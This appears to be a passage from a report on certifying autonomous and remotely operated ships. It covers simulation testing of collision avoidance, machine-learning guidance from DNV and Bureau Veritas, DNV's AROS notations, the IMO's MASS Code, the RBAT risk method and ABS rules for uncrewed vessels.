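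All of this depends on the simulator. The simplest method gives the planning software a ready-made map of surrounding ships, which bypasses the cameras and the image recognition. A system could pass every such test and still hit a boat it never detected. Ringbom and colleagues therefore want simulations to model the sensors and the ship's handling as well, but realistic artificial camera images are hard to produce. Testers can partly make up for this by deliberately adding errors to the map, such as missing boats and wrong positions, to see how many the planner can tolerate. The result sets a limit on the image-recognition software's errors, and the supplier can test the software against that limit separately, on real images.

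DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project on navigation for line-fishing vessels. In it, DNV set out to build a large-scale testing tool for classification work and a method for validating and certifying suppliers' simulators. DNV says it has developed the method and run the fishing case on its own platform.

Ringbom and colleagues also want an independent body to hold the test data and run the tests. They cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a warning of what can happen when manufacturers know a test in advance. A classification society could do this, but it would have to keep the test data secret from developers and test every new version of the software.

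### The case against learning in service

Murray and colleagues call learning during operation "not realistic" at present as part of a safety-certified vehicle's capabilities. For ships that need approval, they therefore reject the definition, used by some researchers, that a system is fully autonomous only if it learns while it operates. Approval verifies what a system can do when it enters service. If the system then changes its own behaviour, it eventually stops being the system that the assessors examined, and it would be hard to prove that the changes had introduced no new risks. This argument does not depend on how capable the model is, so it applies equally to models much better than those of 2022.

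The alternative is to keep the model unchanged in service and retrain it ashore, but then it cannot adapt at sea when traffic changes or new kinds of vessel appear. Retraining can also make a network worse at handling situations it used to handle well, if the new data leave them out. Ringbom and colleagues recommend testing the old and new versions on the same data. Developers can then run the new version at sea without giving it control, and compare the two versions' outputs before switching.

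Murray and colleagues also want the system to detect situations it cannot handle reliably. One method runs the network several times on the same image, leaving out a random selection of its internal weights each time. If the answers differ widely, the system alerts the operator. Approval could then depend partly on whether the system hands over in time, and it would not need to be accurate in every situation. The method fails if the network misses an object in every run, because the answers then agree and the system raises no alarm. Murray and colleagues call for extensive testing of how well models identify their limits.

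### DNV-RP-0665 and Bureau Veritas's NI692

Both societies now have separate documents on machine learning. DNV published its recommended practice, DNV-RP-0665, in October 2023. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes it as a set of assurance activities and requirements meant to keep an application fit for purpose and its risk acceptable. The practice covers the whole life of an application, which matters when developers retrain a model. DNV offers it alongside its energy standards and does not present it as a maritime document. Its requirements are not automatically part of DNV-CG-0264.

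Bureau Veritas' *NI692 Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a guidance note for the marine and offshore industries. It contains definitions, an overview of the life cycle and applicable standards, recommendations for assessment, and worked examples of risk assessment. Bureau Veritas reports that uses of machine learning at sea include recognising nearby objects and planning routes, and it considers the quality of the training data of the utmost importance.

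A supplier of camera software for ships would probably find NI692's examples more relevant and DNV-RP-0665 more useful as a checklist. Neither document is permission to sail, and a supplier seeking DNV's approval would still have to ask DNV which evidence it accepts.

### What DNV's approval of AUTONOMAST established

In November 2026 the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced an approval in principle from DNV for AUTONOMAST, a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. DNV granted the approval under the rules for its AROS notations, and the company says it is the first in the world under those rules. The kit combines radar with 360-degree cameras and, according to the company, avoids obstacles in compliance with COLREG.

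Ozberk (2026) reports in *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* that DNV's assessment covered autonomous navigation, remote supervision, interaction between operators and software, fallback behaviour, and fault handling. As with other approvals in principle, DNV found the design feasible but did not authorise its use. The approval covers the kit, not a particular ship, so an owner who installs the kit still needs approval for the converted vessel and its operation.

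The announcement also gives no failure rate. ST Engineering has tested uncrewed vessels in the busy Singapore Straits since 2008 and had more than 10,000 hours there by 2024, far more experience at sea than most suppliers have. To calculate a failure rate from those hours, an assessor would need to know how many encounters they included, how often the system failed or an operator stepped in, and how much of the software has changed since.

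## From guideline to class notations and the IMO's code

An owner who completes the guideline's process gets an assessment of one project, which outsiders cannot easily compare with assessments of other projects. Since January 2025, DNV has also offered standard labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships, called the AROS notations. The IMO followed in May 2026 with a code that covers many of the same topics as the guideline.

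### The AROS notations

An AROS notation consists of a function, one or more modes of operation, and a location of control. DNV's four functions are navigation, engineering, safety, and operations (work specific to the ship's mission). The mode describes how people and software share decisions. People can control a function from on board, from off the ship, or from both, which DNV calls hybrid control.

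| Mode | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Remote control | A person who is not on the ship |
| Decision support | A person, with advice from the system |
| Supervised autonomy | The system, without waiting for consent, but a person sees what it intends and can stop it |
| Full autonomy | The system, and a person steps in only in exceptional circumstances |

The guideline's 2018 scale had a separate level for software that acts once a person confirms the action. AROS has no equivalent mode, and this software would presumably count as decision support under it, since a person still decides.

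DNV gives the example of a ship with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). AROS-NAV covers navigation, for which the ship uses decision support (DS) in some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy (SA) in others, with hybrid control (HC). AROS-ENG covers the machinery. Engineers can control it remotely (RC), and hybrid control lets the crew run it too. The notations do not show where on the voyage supervised autonomy begins and ends, so a port authority would need the concept of operations to find out.

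Hybrid control also covers a navigator ashore who relies on a lookout on board, an arrangement for which the guideline's 2021 edition had no operating concept.

To obtain a notation, an owner follows the guideline's qualification processes and meets a set of functional requirements. For instance, the ship must be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. DNV keeps the requirements general because it expects designs nobody has thought of yet. It can also evaluate the safety of a pilot phase for owners who need to run trials before settling on a concept. As with the guideline, DNV leaves the final decision to the flag state and coastal states.

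### What DNV's staff wrote about case-by-case approval

In 2026 Vogler, Sames and two DNV colleagues, including the guideline's project manager, Jørgensen, described the problems that AROS is supposed to solve. Early projects had no detailed requirements, so they relied on qualifying each technology case by case and on broad risk-based guidelines. This led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety required and a great deal of engineering work. DNV's own guideline is presumably one of the broad guidelines they meant.

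Their main remedy is to reuse earlier approvals, so that once DNV has qualified a collision-avoidance system, the next owner to install it should not have to start again. They illustrate the notations with a bridge that is unmanned part of the time and with machinery that staff ashore help to control. Nobody yet knows how much work reuse will save. ST Engineering says its AUTONOMAST kit was the first to get an approval in principle under the AROS rules, almost two years after they took effect.

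Vogler and colleagues also say the industry still needs detailed quantitative performance metrics, standard tests that are valid across different operating conditions, and clearer competency standards for remote operators. Without such metrics, a surveyor can establish that a ship has supervised autonomy for navigation but has no agreed figure for how reliably the ship must detect a small boat. As long as suppliers design their own tests, nobody can properly compare the results.

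### From four degrees of autonomy to the MASS Code

The IMO began by checking which of its existing rules stood in the way. In a regulatory scoping exercise, which it finished in 2021, it examined how conventions such as SOLAS and COLREG would apply at four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board.
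3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's own operating system makes the decisions.

These degrees describe whole ships, so they are awkward to apply to a ship that steers itself at sea but has engineers on board. The IMO did not use them in the code that followed. The IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate "to a varying degree" without human interaction, and applies the code to individual functions, even when a crew handles all the others. This approach is closer to DNV's notations, and when DNV launched AROS, it described its definitions as in line with the IMO's plans.

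The two schemes do not match exactly. AROS has a mode for decision support, but it is unclear whether a ship with only that mode is a MASS. According to the code's preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. But under the code, a system is autonomous if it determines "control actions" without human intervention, and control actions include gathering and analysing information.

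The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". The IMO invites governments to put it into effect from 1 July 2026.

The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. SOLAS treats every ship that is not a passenger ship as a cargo ship, so the Code covers large survey vessels. It does not cover passenger ferries, although DNV has used the guideline's approach on them. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to smaller vessels, which would almost certainly include the 24-metre Reach Remote vessels.

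The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Work on this version is due in 2028. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee planned to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to prepare an "experience-building phase". The U.S. Coast Guard expects governments to submit data during this phase on how they implement the Code, so that the IMO can see where the Code needs changes.

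DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. The IMO can also adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. That phase is already short, since governments will have had eighteen months with the voluntary code if work on the mandatory text starts at the beginning of 2028. The voluntary code came in 2026, a year later than DNV expected when it launched AROS, but the 2032 target has not moved.

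### The Code and the guideline compared

Both documents build on MSC.1/Circ.1455, the IMO's procedure for approving alternatives. Under the Code, a ship should reach the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the applicant and the administration agree on the criteria for judging this. The Code gives no figure for that level, so it is still difficult to measure what a good crew contributes.

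The IMO divides approval into five steps, which may overlap.

| Step | Main content |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first design documents, high-level risk assessment, draft list of what the ship must satisfy |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, design philosophies, division of tasks between people and software, deviations from existing rules, plan for verification and validation |
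| Testing and simulation | Tests according to the plan, test reports, updated documents |
| Final approval | Final design, summary of why the ship is equivalent, proposed surveys and operating restrictions |
| Operation | New risk assessment of the affected parts when the concept of operations changes |

An owner who has been through DNV's concept qualification should already have many of these papers.

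The Code's annex recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test but does not allow simulation to replace it. During testing, the administration can issue provisional certificates that let a ship start operating for a limited period in a limited area. These certificates could help owners who, like Reach Subsea, take people off their ships in stages.

The concept of operations is the base document for every step. It contains the ship's "operational envelope", a term Rødseth and colleagues also used. Unlike theirs, the Code's envelope includes the geographic area. A change to the concept of operations can require an additional survey, and a change of flag invalidates the certificate. The Code therefore gives shipowners less flexibility to move and sell ships than Rødseth and colleagues wanted.

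The envelope describes what the whole ship can do, while each system has its own operational design domain. If fog blinds the cameras, they are outside their design domain, but if the ship can still navigate safely by radar within its envelope, it is in a "degraded state" and may continue. Otherwise, it enters a predefined fallback state. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time, as the crewless ship in the narrow channel would need. Anchoring equipment should work remotely or autonomously in these states. If the fallback state fails, a contingency plan applies.

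If intruders compromise the remote control centre, staff should be able to cut its connection to the ship. The ship then enters a fallback state, or control passes to another location, which may be on board.

The IMO is stricter than DNV about staffing. Under its Code, every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever the mode of operation, and the master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. The Code allows engineers to stay on board while navigation moves ashore, as in DNV's remote navigational watch, but the master would have to sail with them, which removes some of the saving.

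It also limits what full autonomy can mean. The crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions, so an unsupervised ship would not comply, however good its software.

A remote control centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, so the Code largely continues the ship-by-ship practice that Neurohr and colleagues criticised. But it lets a company that runs such centres set up its own safety management system for them if the administration agrees. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per centre, though it notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions.

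### Collision avoidance, override and software

Under paragraph 16.4.3 of the Code, a navigation system should have a means of following COLREG to prevent collisions, groundings and "allisions", in which a ship strikes a fixed object. The IMO also expects decisions to change course or speed to be timely and within safe operating limits, and any avoiding action to be based on an assessment of the risk. The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk, as it would if the ship turned away from a tanker and into the path of a ferry.

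The Code sets no numerical limits for any of these, so a supplier still has to justify its own to the administration. It also leaves COLREG unchanged, and does not resolve the conflicts between rules when three ships meet or settle whether cameras and microphones count as a lookout.

Under paragraph 16.5, people should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it controls. A stop button that sends its command through the navigation computer would not be independent, because it would stop working if the computer froze. For an operator ashore, the override also depends on the communications link, which is one reason the ship needs fallback states that work without the link.

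Chapter 10 sets out eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the avoidance of unintended bias. The terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the Code, although the IMO announced it as a way to integrate "AI-enabled" ships. This fits the Code's aim of being technology neutral, but explainability and bias are common concerns about trained models and seldom come up with a conventional autopilot.

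The principles are difficult to apply to a neural network. The IMO wants software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes" and relevant staff to understand how it works and what data it uses. A developer can document the training data and the tests, but usually cannot explain why a network missed a particular buoy. The Code does not specify which kind of explanation is sufficient. It also has only one sentence on bias, which an assessor might apply to a camera system that detects large ships well and kayaks badly because its training data contained few kayaks.

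The standards the IMO lists for this chapter cover software quality, functional safety and cyber security in general, and none is specific to machine learning. A supplier who needs more detail would have to turn to documents such as Bureau Veritas's NI692.

The Code does not forbid learning in service, but the owner should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change. An update that may affect a system's stability can also require an additional survey. These rules could accommodate a model that engineers retrain ashore once a year, but not one that changes itself every day.

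### DNV's part in the Code, and RBAT

DNV reports that members of its approval team take part in the IMO's discussions of the Code "as flag advisory", meaning they advise flag states. It does not name the states or describe what its staff proposed.

The link to the IMO's code is clearer for the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a risk assessment method that DNV developed for EMSA. EMSA commissioned it because flag states could interpret the rules on alternative designs differently and reach different levels of safety. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a draft for an IMO meeting in 2023, proposed RBAT for possible inclusion in the code. The final code lists it in a footnote as one of five references on risk assessment, and applicants may choose another suitable method.

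An RBAT analysis has five parts. The analyst breaks the ship's operation down into single control actions, such as detecting a vessel ahead, and records whether a person or software performs and supervises each one. The analyst then uses guidewords to find ways an action could become unsafe and the worst accident that could follow. Next, the analyst examines the safeguards, including whether they are independent of the system that failed. The analyst then determines the level of risk from the severity of the accident and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Finally, the designers deal with the risks that are too high.

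For EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022), DNV tried the method on three invented fleets: uncrewed cargo ships, small uncrewed passenger ferries, and car ferries with officers on the bridge and remotely controlled machinery. DNV's own experts carried out the test in workshops and found that RBAT could identify the main challenges but needed changes to distinguish levels of risk more accurately. Deciding whether safeguards were independent took particular effort. EMSA wanted consistency between countries, but a test within one company cannot show whether two administrations would reach the same result. DNV tested the method further in 2023, and *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out a later version.

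Some of the Code's definitions are very close to those in the 2022 report. Both define an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". But DNV took many of its definitions from international standards that the Code's drafters could also consult, so the similar wording does not prove that either document borrowed from the other. The Code names neither DNV nor DNV-CG-0264, and any influence of the guideline on the Code is undocumented. The guideline and the Code both draw on MSC.1/Circ.1455, which could explain much of the similarity.

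### What the Code leaves to classification societies

Under the Code, an administration can let a classification society issue the full certificates for the ship and its remote control centre, but only the administration should issue provisional ones. The IMO also provides for third-party verification of tests and lets an administration accept a different approval process. DNV could therefore keep using concept qualification where a flag state agrees. System qualification fits into the third step, in which the applicant tests individual systems.

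The larger opening for classification societies is technical, because somebody has to translate the Code's goals, such as "timely" action, into detection ranges, response times and test programmes. The societies do this for conventional ships, and nothing in the Code prevents them from doing it for autonomous and remotely operated ones. They have still more room with ferries and small craft, since the Code does not cover ferries and only encourages governments to apply it to small craft.

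The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society, has just published requirements for small craft. They apply to vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with nobody on board (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). They cover the structure and machinery as well as autonomous functions and fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose between full classification and certification by an independent third party. The ABS requirements cover the whole of one type of vessel, while DNV adds AROS notations for individual functions to a ship's ordinary class. The owner of a small survey drone may find the ABS document easier to use, but it doesn't cover a large cargo ship whose owner wants to automate only the lookout.

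Both societies set goals and functional requirements, and their staff describe similar gaps. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, notes that there is no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation and suggests standardised virtual tests, which could also give regulators data. If each society developed its own benchmark, a supplier might have to pass a different test for each one. The societies' existing joint body, the International Association of Classification Societies, gave the IMO technical advice on the Code and could agree on one benchmark for all of them.
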